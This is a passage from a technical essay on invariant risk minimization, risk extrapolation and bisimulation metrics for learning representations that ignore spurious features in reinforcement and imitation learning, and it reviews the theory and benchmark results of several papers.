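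Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRMv1 on images. They coloured handwritten digits red or green so that colour predicted the label better than shape did. The strength of the colour correlation differed slightly between the two training environments, and its direction was reversed at test. Standard training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below the 73.0% test accuracy of a model given the digits in grey. Their theorem requires many more environments than this experiment used. For a linear representation of rank $r$ on $d$ inputs, it requires more than $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently different environments, which is more than 52 for $d=100$ and $r=50$. They have no corresponding proof for nonlinear representations.

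### What replaces the label for an agent

An agent gets no label for the right action, and its data change as its policy changes, so adapting invariant risk minimization (IRM) to agents requires deciding which prediction should be invariant.

The penalty is easiest to adapt to imitation learning. The dataset is fixed and the expert's recorded actions serve as labels, so the penalty can be added to the imitation loss with little change. A reward model also has observed targets, the agent's rewards, and in a block MDP the reward depends on the hidden state in the same way in every environment. But as the cart-pole example showed, a representation that predicts the immediate reward well may leave out the velocities.

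The penalty is harder to apply to the critic, because the critic's target depends on the policy, though Zhang and colleagues put it there for the IRM baseline in their cart-pole experiment. If the policy still reacts to the lamp, the robot will act differently from the same position in different corridors and earn different returns. The correct value of that position then differs between corridors, so the penalty applies even to an accurate critic until the policy stops using the lamp.

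The remaining option is to require the action predictor (the actor) to be invariant. The actor has no target, so the return replaces the risk.

Each option also needs environment labels. "Invariant Risk Minimization" (Arjovsky et al.) ends with a dialogue in which one character suggests treating reinforcement learning episodes as environments. Episodes drawn from a single distribution would not be enough, because random subsets of one dataset do not make diverse environments, according to the same paper. Someone has to create or record a systematic difference between the environments.

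### Invariant Policy Optimization

Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, chose the action predictor. Writing $J^d$ for the expected return in training environment $d$, their objective is

$$\max_{\Phi,\,\pi} \sum_d J^d(\pi \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\bar{\pi}} J^d(\bar{\pi} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } d.$$

They do not use the gradient penalty. They borrow a reformulation by Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, that treats the training environments as players in a game. Each environment $d$ has its own policy $\pi^d$, but the agent always acts on the average of them all. For discrete actions the algorithm averages the scores that the policies give to each action, and for continuous actions it averages the means and standard deviations of their action distributions. Training repeats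 these steps:

1. Optionally, update the shared encoder $\Phi$ with PPO to raise the total return.
2. Take one environment and update its policy with PPO so that the average policy earns more there, holding the other policies fixed.
3. Recompute the average and move on to the next environment.

At an equilibrium of the game, changing an environment's policy cannot raise the average policy's return in that environment. Under mild technical conditions, these equilibria correspond to the invariant policies. Taking turns is a heuristic that may not reach an equilibrium. Sonar and colleagues found little benefit in learning $\Phi$, so they fixed it to the identity in two of their three experiments, leaving all the filtering to the policies.

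The first experiment is a linear control problem with a 20-dimensional state $s$ and a cost that is quadratic in the state and actions. The observation contains $W_c s$, which is the same in every environment, and $W_d s$, a high-dimensional mixture of the state whose matrix $W_d$ is drawn at random for each environment. The second part carries information about the state, so it is closer to the lamp than to the video on the wall, although Sonar and colleagues call it a distractor. They tested the agent in a new environment. The costs below are averaged over ten seeds, and lower is better.

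| Method | 2 environments, 1,000 extra dimensions | 5 environments, 1,000 extra dimensions | 10 environments, 1,000 extra dimensions | 5 environments, 100 extra dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on pooled cost | 97.7 | 78.6 | 68.8 | 46.3 |
| The same with a two-layer linear policy | 86.2 | 64.5 | 51.4 | 36.3 |
| Invariant Policy Optimization, fixed encoder | 78.8 | 52.3 | 43.2 | 42.5 |
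| Invariant Policy Optimization, learned encoder | 71.3 | 53.9 | 45.3 | 38.5 |
| Controller that sees the true state | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

With ten environments, the fixed-encoder version removes about 70% of the excess cost of pooled gradient descent over the ideal controller. Replacing the policy matrix with a product of two matrices, which adds no expressive power and uses no environment labels, alone achieves 17.4 of the 25.6 points of improvement. With only 100 extra dimensions, this change beats both versions of the invariant method.

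In the second experiment, an agent in a small grid world has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The key's colour defines the environment. Sonar and colleagues trained agents on 48 layouts, half with red keys and half with green, and tested them with grey keys. PPO on the pooled layouts scored 0.80 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across ten seeds. Invariant Policy Optimization scored 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Invariant Policy Optimization was more consistent, but the 0.05 difference in average score could easily be chance given how much the PPO runs varied.

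In any case, the constraint does not explain the difference. When the encoder is the identity, an observation with a red key is never the same as one with a green key, so a policy with one rule for red keys and another for green can be optimal in both environments, and therefore invariant by this definition, whatever it does with a grey key. PPO scored 0.94 in both training environments, the same as Invariant Policy Optimization. If the improvement is real, it must come from how the averaged policies train, or perhaps from their learning rate, which was half that of PPO.

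In the third experiment, a simulated robot opens doors with a hook. The two training environments had hinge friction of 0 and 0.1, and the test doors had friction between 1.1 and 1.5. Friction changes the dynamics, so the task falls outside the block MDP setting. Invariant Policy Optimization had a success rate 2 to 4 percentage points higher than pooled PPO at every friction level, for example 87.4% against 83.4% at 1.4. With five seeds and standard deviations of around 10 points at that level, these differences are weak evidence that the method helps. The robot's behaviour is more suggestive. In three of the five PPO runs, it pushed the handle with the outside of the hook, which works on loose hinges but less reliably on stiff ones. In all five runs of the invariant method, it hooked the handle properly.

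### Imitating an expert across environments

In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023) consider an agent that learns only from recordings of an expert, with no rewards and no chance to practise. They assume that each observation combines a shared state, on which the expert's actions depend, with noise whose behaviour may differ between environments.

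Their method draws more on MISA than on IRM. It has the same shared encoder, environment-specific encoders, dynamics models and adversarial classifier, and adds a loss that reduces the mutual information between the shared and noise encodings, so that neither contains information about the other. The policy takes only the shared encoding as input and learns to reproduce the expert's actions.

Copying actions alone is fragile, because small mistakes lead the agent into situations that the expert never faced. Bica and colleagues therefore fit an energy function that is low for observations like the expert's and high for others. They then use the learned dynamics to predict the observation that would follow the policy's action, and train the policy to keep its energy low.

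All their experiments use two training environments that they constructed. In three control tasks, they added copies of three state variables. They multiplied the copies by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by a random number between −1 and 1 at test. In the Atari game BeamRider, they rotated the training frames ten degrees to the left or right and left the test frames upright. They report that, with 1 to 20 expert recordings per environment, their method consistently earned higher test returns than the alternatives.

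The clearest results come from intensive-care records, where the task was to predict whether clinicians put a patient on a ventilator. Bica and colleagues added variables that matched the clinician's decision 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 80% at test. A learner that predicted the opposite of these variables would do well in training but badly at test. Behaviour cloning, the standard training method for imitation, reached 78.3% test accuracy, and the invariant method reached 85.5%.

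Bica and colleagues also tested IRM directly on an imitation loss by adding the IRMv1 penalty to four existing imitation algorithms. On the hospital data, the penalty raised the accuracy of behaviour cloning by 0.8 points and lowered that of the other three algorithms by 0.1 to 2.8 points. In the control tasks, it generally did not improve results and made training less stable. The gain of their own method must therefore come from its other losses.

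### Risk extrapolation and the reward model

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, drop the condition on the last layer and compare only the risks. If a predictor does better in one training environment than in another, a new environment that differs in the same direction but more strongly could make it much worse. Their method, V-REx, penalizes the variance of the risks across the $m$ training environments:

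$$R_{\text{V-REx}} = \sum_{e=1}^m R^e + \beta \operatorname{Var}\big(R^1,\dots,R^m\big).$$

Setting $\beta=0$ gives standard training, and a large $\beta$ may raise the error in the easiest environment to the level of the others.

Equal risk is a reasonable sign of a causal predictor only if the environments are equally hard to predict. They are not in the regression with $X_1$ and $X_2$, where the causal predictor has errors of 1 and 4. Predicting $\hat{Y}=X_2$ has an error of 1 in both environments, so V-REx favours the spurious feature. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In their simulations, IRM did well and V-REx did badly when the noise in the target varied between environments. V-REx has the advantage when the distribution of inputs also shifts, and it outperformed IRM on a version of the coloured digits that combined both kinds of shift.

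Reinforcement learning has both difficulties because a changing policy shifts the inputs and some situations are noisier than others. To see which matters more, Krueger and colleagues trained SAC agents on DeepMind Control suite tasks, using state readings instead of pixels. As in the cart-pole experiment of Zhang and colleagues, the agent saw a noisy state and a clean copy of one or two variables, with the copy multiplied by 1 and 2 in the two training environments and by 3 at test. Krueger and colleagues applied the invariance objective to an auxiliary reward model, which predicted the next three rewards from the next three actions. Predicting three steps ahead should help with the missing velocities, because a velocity soon affects the positions that the reward depends on.

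The penalty's weight and timing were tuned on cart-pole swing-up, and the same settings were then used for ten runs each of Walker Walk and Finger Spin. V-REx outperformed both IRM and standard training on the two tasks. The paper reports learning curves but no final scores, so the size of the gain is hard to state. Tuning on a separate task makes the comparison fairer, but the test environment extends the difference between the training environments, which is exactly the kind of shift V-REx assumes.

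### When pooling the data is enough

In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) asked when an agent needs invariance. They studied contextual bandits, in which the agent sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward, and the action does not affect later rounds. Each context comes with an environment label, which in their application to dosing the drug warfarin is a proxy for the continent where the data were collected.

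Their main example has a hidden variable $U$ and two observed ones. The first, $X_1 = \gamma_e U + \varepsilon$, has a coefficient $\gamma_e$ that depends on the environment, while the second, $X_2$, affects the reward directly. Action 0 adds $U$ to the reward and action 1 subtracts it. If $\gamma_e = 1$ in training, a positive $X_1$ suggests a positive $U$, so an agent trained in the standard way chooses action 0. If $\gamma_e = -1$ at test, this is the wrong choice. When $X_2$ has no effect and the noise terms are standard normal, this agent averages a reward of about 0.56 per round in training and −0.56 at test, while a policy that ignores $X_1$ averages zero in both.

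Saengkyongam and colleagues look for sets of variables such that the distribution of the reward conditional on them is the same in every environment, and then optimize a policy that uses only such a set. They prove that the best policy of this kind does at least as well as any constant action in every environment, including unseen ones. If the possible environments also include ones that cut the link between $U$ and $X_1$, no other policy has a better worst case under further assumptions. The theory requires no particular number of training environments, but they must differ enough that any set that is invariant across them is invariant across all possible environments.

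These sets are harder to find from recorded data if the policy that collected the data used $X_1$. The environment then influenced the policy's actions through $X_1$, and the rewards through those actions, so even $X_2$ fails a simple invariance test. This problem affects any agent learning from its own experience. Saengkyongam and colleagues correct for it by resampling the data to imitate a policy that uses only the variables under test.

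They also prove that none of this is necessary if nothing relevant is hidden, because ordinary policy optimization on the pooled data, using all the variables, already gives the best worst-case return. A block MDP is close to this case, because each observation determines the hidden state. In the corridor, using the lamp would not improve the return of an agent trained in the standard way on unlimited data. However, the proof assumes that every context can occur in every environment. A grey key or a copied variable multiplied by 3 breaks that assumption, which the guarantees for invariant policies also require.

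## Why invariance penalties often fail to beat standard training

Saengkyongam and colleagues identify cases where an agent does not need an invariance constraint. Even where the constraint would be useful, training with it often produces a predictor no better than one from standard training. One theoretical explanation is that there may be too few training environments to expose the spurious features. Another is that the gradient penalty in IRMv1 enforces a weaker condition than the constraint it replaces.

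### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a classification problem in which the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with fixed probabilities. Two groups of features depend on it:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The invariant features $z_c$ follow the same distribution in every environment. The mean and variance of the $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$ depend on the environment $e$. The learner receives $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ loses no information, and has unlimited data from each of $E$ training environments.

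Suppose $f$ and the representation are linear. If $E > d_e$, every non-trivial solution of the IRM constraint ignores $z_e$, apart from degenerate cases. If $E \le d_e$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint exactly and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor. Minimizing the IRM objective perfectly then selects a predictor that relies on spurious features.

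For example, suppose the learner has to predict whether the robot is near the marker, and both a lamp and a buzzer respond to the robot's position. In the first corridor the lamp's signal has mean $y$ and the buzzer's has mean $2y$. In the second corridor these means are swapped. Both signals have noise of variance 1 in every corridor. Each signal on its own needs a different weight in each corridor, so the constraint excludes it. Their sum has mean $3y$ and variance 2 in both corridors, so the same weight is best in both and the constraint allows it. Adding a third training corridor where both signals have mean $y$ would rule out the sum, because it would need a different weight there. Without such a corridor, the predictor can rely on the sum and would be misled in a new corridor that reverses both signals. If the invariant features separate the two labels less cleanly than the sum does,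 a predictor that uses only the sum makes fewer training errors than the invariant predictor.

The number of environments that Arjovsky and colleagues show to be sufficient grows with the dimension of the whole input. Rosenfeld and colleagues give a threshold that depends only on the number of spurious features, and they prove that fewer environments are not enough. Images can still require many environments, because a video background can vary in many ways. The agent experiments of Zhang, Krueger, Bica and their respective colleagues each used two training environments, which by this threshold is enough for only one spurious feature.

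With a nonlinear encoder, the number of environments no longer settles the matter. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct an encoder that draws a ball around each cluster of spurious feature values seen in training. Inside the balls, it outputs only $z_c$. Outside them, it outputs $z_e$ as well, and the last layer uses both as standard training would. With unit variance, the fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

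$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big),$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls. For $d_e = 100$ and $\epsilon = 2$, this is about four in a million. The IRM penalty shrinks with $p_\epsilon^2$, so the encoder looks almost perfectly invariant. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, however, nearly every observation falls outside the balls and gets the same prediction that standard training would give. If the spurious correlation also reverses strongly enough, the error rate can exceed 97%. Similar results hold for V-REx.

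This proves only that such an encoder exists. It does not show that gradient descent would find one, and I see no reason why a network should learn sharply bounded balls.

 A milder version seems more plausible, in which the network ignores backgrounds that resemble the training ones and reacts to unfamiliar ones.

### A penalty that checks only the scale

Even with enough environments, the practical penalty can select the wrong predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the coloured-digit task to two bits. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first bit, $X_1$, stands for the digit's shape and differs from $Y$ 10% of the time in every environment. The second, $X_2$, stands for its colour and differs from $Y$ at a rate $\beta$, which is 20% in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% at test.

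Let $a$ be the prediction when both bits are $+1$, and $b$ the prediction when $X_1 = +1$ and $X_2 = -1$. Opposite inputs get opposite predictions. For squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

$$a^2(0.9-0.8\beta) + b^2(0.1+0.8\beta) = a(0.9-\beta) + b(\beta-0.1).$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so a pair $(a,b)$ that satisfies the equation for two values of $\beta$ satisfies it for all of them, and adding more environments of this kind does not rule out any more pairs. Two of the four such pairs have $a=b$. They are the invariant predictor (0.8) and the predictor that always outputs zero. The other two have $a+b=1.25$ and use colour. One of these has the lowest training loss of the four, so IRMv1 selects it when $\lambda$ is very large.

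| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Loss at $\beta=0.2$ | Loss at $\beta=0.25$ | Test loss at $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The IRMv1 predictor depends on colour more than the predictor from standard training does, and raising $\lambda$ increases that dependence. It violates the full constraint, because the average label when both bits are $+1$ is about 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other. The IRMv1 penalty does not detect this because it tests only whether rescaling all the predictions together would reduce the loss. The predictions are too high when the bits agree and too low when they disagree, and the two errors cancel.

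Whether the penalty fails depends on the error rates. With the rates that Arjovsky and colleagues used, where colour predicts the label better than shape does, the penalty selects the invariant predictor. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with unfavourable rates, IRMv1 did about as well as standard training.

They also found that the constraint is fragile when data are limited. In an example with three environments, changing the error rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling noise might, made the zero predictor the solution at very large $\lambda$. A moderate $\lambda$ is safer, but they knew of no principled way to choose it.

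### DomainBed and the choice of settings

The way $\lambda$ was chosen affects how to interpret the early successes. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1 on coloured digits partly by accuracy in the test environment, and chose those for standard training arbitrarily. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the DomainBed benchmark to make such comparisons fair.

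The first release covered nine algorithms and seven image datasets, each divided into environments such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment at a time, trained on the rest and tried 20 random settings per algorithm. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. On the five datasets of natural images and drawings, every algorithm started from ResNet-50, a large standard image network, and used the same augmentation, such as random crops and colour changes.

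They compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings. The first picks the setting with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the training environments. The second leaves out each training environment in turn and picks the setting with the best average accuracy on the omitted ones. The third, called the oracle, uses data from the test environment, which a practitioner would not have. The table gives percentage accuracy in the unseen environment.

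| Selection rule | Algorithm | Coloured digits | PACS | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | Standard training | 52.0 | 85.7 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 67.0 |
| | IRM | 51.8 | 84.4 | 47.9 | 35.7 | 66.0 |
| Leave one out | Standard training | 34.2 | 83.3 | 46.2 | 40.8 | 63.8 |
| | IRM | 36.3 | 82.9 | 44.0 | 35.3 | 62.9 |
| Oracle | Standard training | 58.5 | 87.1 | 52.7 | 41.6 | 68.9 |
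| | IRM | 70.2 | 84.6 | 50.9 | 36.0 | 69.2 |

No algorithm beat the average of standard training by more than one point under any rule. IRM beat it only with the oracle, and only because of the coloured digits. On the other six datasets, IRM's oracle average was about 1.8 points lower than that of standard training.

On the coloured digits, a network that uses colour can score higher in the training environments than one that has learned to ignore it, so choosing settings by training accuracy tends to discard the runs in which the penalty worked. The same problem arises for agents if an experimenter picks $\lambda$ by training return. Reusing settings tuned on another task, as Krueger and colleagues did, works only if the tasks are similar enough.

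### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Recent results on these benchmarks still do not show invariance penalties beating standard training. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists average accuracies of 59.8% for standard training and 52.2% for IRM on four DomainBed datasets. The gap on the same four datasets was under two points in the 2020 release. The newer paper proposes a rival method, and differences in tuning may account for much of the change.

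A gain can also depend on how much of the network is trained. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proposes a causal method that scored highest in every comparison on three datasets when the pretrained image network stayed fixed. When the whole network was trained and photographs were the unseen environment, the method reached 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for standard training and 95.2% for IRM. This is a single, easy test environment, so it leaves little room for differences between methods.

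Baseline accuracy also varies between studies. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran a method that adds a compression penalty to standard training. The method's published accuracy on Terra Incognita was 56.4%, but it reached only 50.3% in the rerun. Standard training scored 46.1% in an earlier benchmark and 49.0% in the rerun, where the method therefore led by 1.3 points.

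In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a DomainBed-style protocol to data that combine video, sound, text and other signals. They trained 7,402 networks and describe the gains of specialized methods as marginal, but their results are more mixed. The best method beat standard training by about one point on sentiment analysis and by more than eight on fault diagnosis in motors. Rankings also changed between tasks, and a method that led on some kitchen videos came last on the motors. They did not test IRM, so the study is evidence about the wider field rather than about this penalty.

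The approaches that beat standard training on DomainBed mostly do not rely on invariance. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) identifies two such approaches: ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, and weight averaging, which merges their parameters.

### Replies from the defenders of invariance

One reply is that these benchmarks lack the problem that IRM addresses. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) observe that on most of them, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the test environment. This relation should weaken or reverse if a spurious feature helped in training and did serious harm at test. They conclude that most popular benchmarks cannot show the benefit of removing spurious features.

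Averaging over test examples can also hide the harm from spurious correlations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can result from pooling dissimilar test examples, and they use a gradient-based search to find subsets on which it fails. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the relation reversed on coloured digits and satellite images when networks fitted noisy labels exactly. Early stopping restored it on the satellite images.

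Standard training's strong results on DomainBed may partly reflect pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes DomainBed for not addressing the role of pretrained weights, and *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that web-scale training data may already contain the supposedly unseen environments. An agent that learns its encoder from scratch lacks this advantage, so standard training may not do as well for it as on DomainBed.

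When the shortcut does reverse, IRM can beat standard training by a wide margin. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on three text datasets with three ways of generating a shortcut, such as inserting words that usually match the label. The shortcut's strength differed between two training environments, and its direction reversed at test. IRM beat standard training in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points of accuracy on data like the training data. The largest gain was in classifying film plots as thriller or romance, where standard training scored 14.7% and IRM 72.8%.

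They then used the naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in online biographies. They resampled the data so that the correlation was 99% in one training environment, 80% in the other and fully reversed at test time. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% to 78.8%.

These results fit the theory better than they might seem to, because each test had essentially one shortcut and two environments, which satisfies the condition $E > d_e$. Grunenwald and colleagues also kept the language encoder fixed and trained only a linear layer, which could not isolate the balls in the nonlinear construction. It is not known whether the gains would persist if the whole network were trained.

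The environments must also differ in a useful way. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) starts with three environments of coloured digits. Colour agrees with the label in two of them and has the opposite relation in the third. Adding a fourth environment with the usual correlation left accuracy in the reversed environment far below the median accuracy. Adding one with a reversed correlation instead brought the two accuracies much closer, even for the baseline algorithms.

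Better optimization helps in some cases. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compared a plain penalty with an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight on each constraint during training. On a synthetic classification task, IRMv1 with the plain penalty ended with a test loss of 0.69, the same as always predicting 50% for each class. The augmented Lagrangian reduced this to 0.51, compared with 1.16 for standard training and 0.47 for the ideal predictor. But on one version of the coloured digits, the test loss stayed at 0.69 even with the augmented Lagrangian.

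Even a well-optimized penalty needs the right weight, $\lambda$. When Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews as a shortcut for the classifier, $\lambda=10$ raised overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. With $\lambda=100$, the classifier depended much less on the names, but accuracy fell to 70.4%. Kamath and colleagues suggest that $\lambda$ should grow with the amount of data. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) extrapolates the penalty beyond the training environments to compensate for having few of them.

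### Additional difficulties for agents

An agent faces all these problems and at least three more. There is less evidence for the additional ones, and much of it comes from supervised learning.

The first reason is that the policy determines the data. If the robot follows the lamp early in training, its position and actions become correlated with the lamp in ways that a different policy would not produce. As the policy improves, the robot also reaches states missing from the earlier data, where invariance has not been tested. Saengkyongam and colleagues showed mathematically how a policy that uses a spurious variable distorts invariance tests. Their experiment on generalization used 10,000 samples from a fixed initial policy. It showed that the invariant policy's worst-case loss stays bounded in unseen environments, but it did not measure what happens when the policy and the data change together.

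The critic adds a moving target. Its training target is usually the reward plus the discounted value that the critic itself assigns to the next state. Suppose every step earns a reward of 1 in every corridor and $\gamma=0.99$, so the true value is 100 everywhere. There is no spurious feature to remove. If the critic currently outputs $Q$ everywhere, its target is $1+0.99Q$, and the squared-error loss and the IRMv1 penalty are

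$$(1-0.01Q)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4Q^2(1-0.01Q)^2.$$

As $Q$ rises from 10 to 50 to 90, the loss falls from 0.81 to 0.25 to 0.01, while the penalty rises from 324 to 2,500 and then returns to 324. The penalty is large only because the critic is still learning. The ratio of penalty to loss grows by a factor of 81, so no fixed $\lambda$ keeps the balance between them constant. This argument rests on the form of the loss, and the cart-pole experiment of Zhang and colleagues, which put an IRM penalty on the critic, did not separate the effect of moving targets from other causes.

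Finally, the agent may visit different states in different environments even when rewards and dynamics are the same. Suppose the reward model's unavoidable squared error is 1 near the marker and 4 far from it. If the robot is near the marker 80% of the time in one corridor and 20% of the time in the other, the correct model's average error is 1.6 in the first corridor and 3.4 in the second. V-REx penalizes this difference even though the model is correct in both. IRM does not have this problem with an exactly correct model, but it compares predictions only where the environments produce the same representation, so it can't compare them if the visited states don't overlap.

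Supervised experiments confirm part of this. In *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024), V-REx failed to learn the invariant predictor when the distribution of the invariant features differed between environments and some inputs were noisier than others. Reweighting the examples to make the environments comparable fixed this. For agents, the closest evidence is the success of Han and colleagues' matched action replays, which shows only indirectly how much the mismatch harms an invariance penalty.

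These difficulties cannot be the whole explanation, because the penalty also barely improved behaviour cloning in Bica and colleagues' hospital experiment, where the data and labels were fixed.

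## What a bisimulation metric measures

Bisimulation works within a single environment, whereas invariance penalties need labelled training environments that differ in the right ways. Under bisimulation, a feature is irrelevant if changing it affects neither the rewards nor the task-relevant future, whatever the agent does. The idea comes from concurrency theory, a branch of computer science, where it describes when two processes behave identically.

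### From an equivalence to a distance

Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) adapted bisimulation to MDPs so that they could shrink a large MDP by merging equivalent states. An equivalence relation on states is a bisimulation relation if any two equivalent states $i$ and $j$ satisfy

$$R(i,a) = R(j,a) \quad \text{and} \quad P(C \mid i,a) = P(C \mid j,a)$$

for every action $a$ and every equivalence class $C$. Two states are bisimilar if some such relation links them.

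The definition is circular because it refers to the classes it defines, but an algorithm can find the classes by repeated splitting. It starts with all states in one class and splits that class by reward. It then splits any class whose members move into the existing classes with different probabilities, and repeats this step until no class splits further. In cart-pole, the first split separates states by cart position and pole angle, and later splits separate them by velocity. The algorithm thus works backwards from the reward to the variables that affect it, directly or indirectly.

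As a smaller example, suppose the robot in the corridor is in one of two absorbing states, which it can never leave. At every step, it earns 1 if it is standing on the marker and 0 if it has fallen over. The wall behind it turns red or blue at random. This gives four observations, which the first split divides into "standing" and "fallen". No further split is needed, and the wall's colour does not affect the result.

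A robot in mid-step receives no reward yet, and it will either land on the marker, with probability $p$, or fall. Two such states with $p=0.50$ and $p=0.51$ are not bisimilar, although the difference hardly matters. An agent that estimates these probabilities from data will almost never find two that are exactly equal.

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (a paper first published in 2004), replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance:

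$$d(i,j) = \max_a \Big[(1-c)\,\big|R(i,a)-R(j,a)\big| + c\,W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid i,a),\,P(\cdot \mid j,a);\,d\big)\Big].$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future relative to the immediate reward. $W_1$ is again the Wasserstein distance, here with each unit of probability moved from state $k$ to state $l$ weighted by $d(k,l)$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so do the distances, and $d(i,j)=0$ exactly when $i$ and $j$ are bisimilar.

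Because the transport cost is $d$ itself, moving probability from a red-walled image to a blue-walled image of the same posture adds nothing to the distance. Total variation, a simpler measure, compares two distributions state by state, so it would assign the maximum distance to two distributions over next images whenever their backgrounds never matched. Ferns and colleagues also tested a version that applies total variation to the bisimulation classes, which avoids this problem but requires finding the classes first. On a small grid world, this version was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute than the Wasserstein version. With a high discount factor, however, it jumped from merging no states to merging all of them as the allowed distance rose.

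### Why the recursion has a solution

The distance $d$ appears on both sides of its own definition, so we have to show that a solution exists. The right-hand side is an operation that takes one distance function and returns another. If two distance functions differ by at most $\delta$ for every pair of states, the resulting Wasserstein distances also differ by at most $\delta$, so the outputs differ by at most $c\delta$. Because each application shrinks the difference by this factor, there is exactly one solution, called the fixed point, and repeated application converges to it from any starting point. Starting from $d=0$, the error after $n$ rounds is at most $c^n$. Getting within 0.01 takes 7 rounds for $c=0.5$ and 459 for $c=0.99$.

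With $c=\gamma=0.5$ in the corridor, the distance between standing and fallen is 0.5 after one round, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. It converges to $d=1$, the solution of $d = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5\,d$. Two images of the same posture in front of different walls have equal rewards and lead to the same posture, so their distance starts at 0 and stays there. The two mid-step states differ by 0.01 in their chance of landing on the marker, so their distance is $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$.

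### The bound on optimal values

Ferns and colleagues prove that if $c \geq \gamma$, then

$$\big|V^*(i) - V^*(j)\big| \leq \frac{d(i,j)}{1-c},$$

where $V^*$ is the value under an optimal policy. In the corridor, standing is worth $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$ and falling is worth 0. The bound is $1/0.5 = 2$, so it holds with equality. For two walls behind the same posture, the bound is 0 and the values are indeed equal.

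The proof is by induction. The difference in optimal value between two states is at most the largest difference, over all actions, in immediate reward plus discounted expected future value. The Wasserstein distance limits the difference in expected future value as long as future values differ no faster than the distance allows, which the induction establishes. The condition on $c$ is necessary. With $c=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the distance between standing and fallen is still 1 and the formula still gives 2, but the true difference in value is 10.

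The bound becomes weak when states a small but nonzero distance apart are merged. If every state in a cluster lies within $\varepsilon$ of a central one and $c=\gamma$, the simplest guarantee of Ferns and colleagues allows an error of up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the optimal value. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this is 2, and the maximum value is 10. For the same $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it is 200, which exceeds the maximum value of 100, so the bound guarantees nothing.

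The bound also works in only one direction, because states with equal values can be far apart. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) gives an example with two states and two actions. The first action earns a steady reward in one state, and the second action earns the same reward in the other. The states have the same optimal value, but the metric compares them under the same action, so the distance between them is as large as possible. Castro calls this pessimistic, since the maximum covers every action, including ones that no sensible agent would take. The separation is still useful for an encoder, because the policy has to be able to tell an image with the marker to the robot's left from one with the marker to its right.

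Finally, the bound applies only to optimal values. Suppose a policy makes the agent walk to the marker when the wall is red and lie down when it is blue. Two such images that differ only in wall color have distance 0, but their values under this policy differ.

### Why images rule out the exact metric

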